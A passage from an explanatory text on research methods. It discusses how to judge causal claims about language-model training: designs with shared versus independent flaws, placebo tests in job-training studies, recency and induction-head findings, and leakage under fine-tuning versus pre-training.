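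Researchers have checked some other methods against experiments, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues did this by retraining a model with its texts in new orders, and Jin and colleagues by fine-tuning base models. Such a test applies most directly to its own setting. For example, a method that works for randomly ordered texts may fail when a filter has selected the texts.

### Agreement between designs

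Another way to check a result is to see whether designs with different weaknesses agree. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) finds that comparisons of existing models are typically vulnerable to hidden confounders, that experiments inside a single training run are typically vulnerable to interference, and that studies using small models or cheaper treatments typically risk measuring a real effect that differs from the one of interest.

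Suppose a treatment has no effect, but each of two designs has a 20% chance of wrongly finding one. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If both errors come from the same flaw, both will be wrong 20% of the time, and the second design provides no additional evidence.

The job-training data illustrate the second case. Imbens and Xu found that various modern methods gave similar estimates once trainees were compared with similar men. But the methods generally failed a placebo test in which the outcome was earnings before the training, which the programme could not have affected. The methods all relied on the assumption that the recorded characteristics captured every relevant difference between trainees and other men, so their agreement could not test it.

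The evidence that language models remember recent texts better is closer to the first case. Lesci and colleagues found this by using difference-in-differences, Kuditipudi and colleagues by correlating predictions with training order, and Wei and colleagues by choosing when to insert texts. Unsuitable held-out text could bias the first study but not the second, which did not depend on a comparison with held-out text. Errors in Pythia's published data order could affect the first two studies but not the third, where the researchers controlled the timing. It is hard to think of a single flaw that would produce the same pattern in all three.

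Agreement between studies is less convincing when their flaws, even if different, bias the results in the same direction. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations and Şahin and colleagues' training experiment both suggest that few-shot accuracy in larger models hardly depends on induction heads. But other heads can take over after an ablation, and a network can learn a substitute during training, so both experiments could understate how much induction heads normally contribute.

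When designs give different results, they may be measuring different effects. König and colleagues give the example of research on whether models leak private text. Many studies fine-tune a model on the text several times. This usually causes more leakage than training on it once during pre-training, when models tend to forget early examples quickly. Both results can be correct for their own treatment, but a developer who applied the fine-tuning result to pre-training could reduce a model's performance to prevent leakage that would not have occurred.
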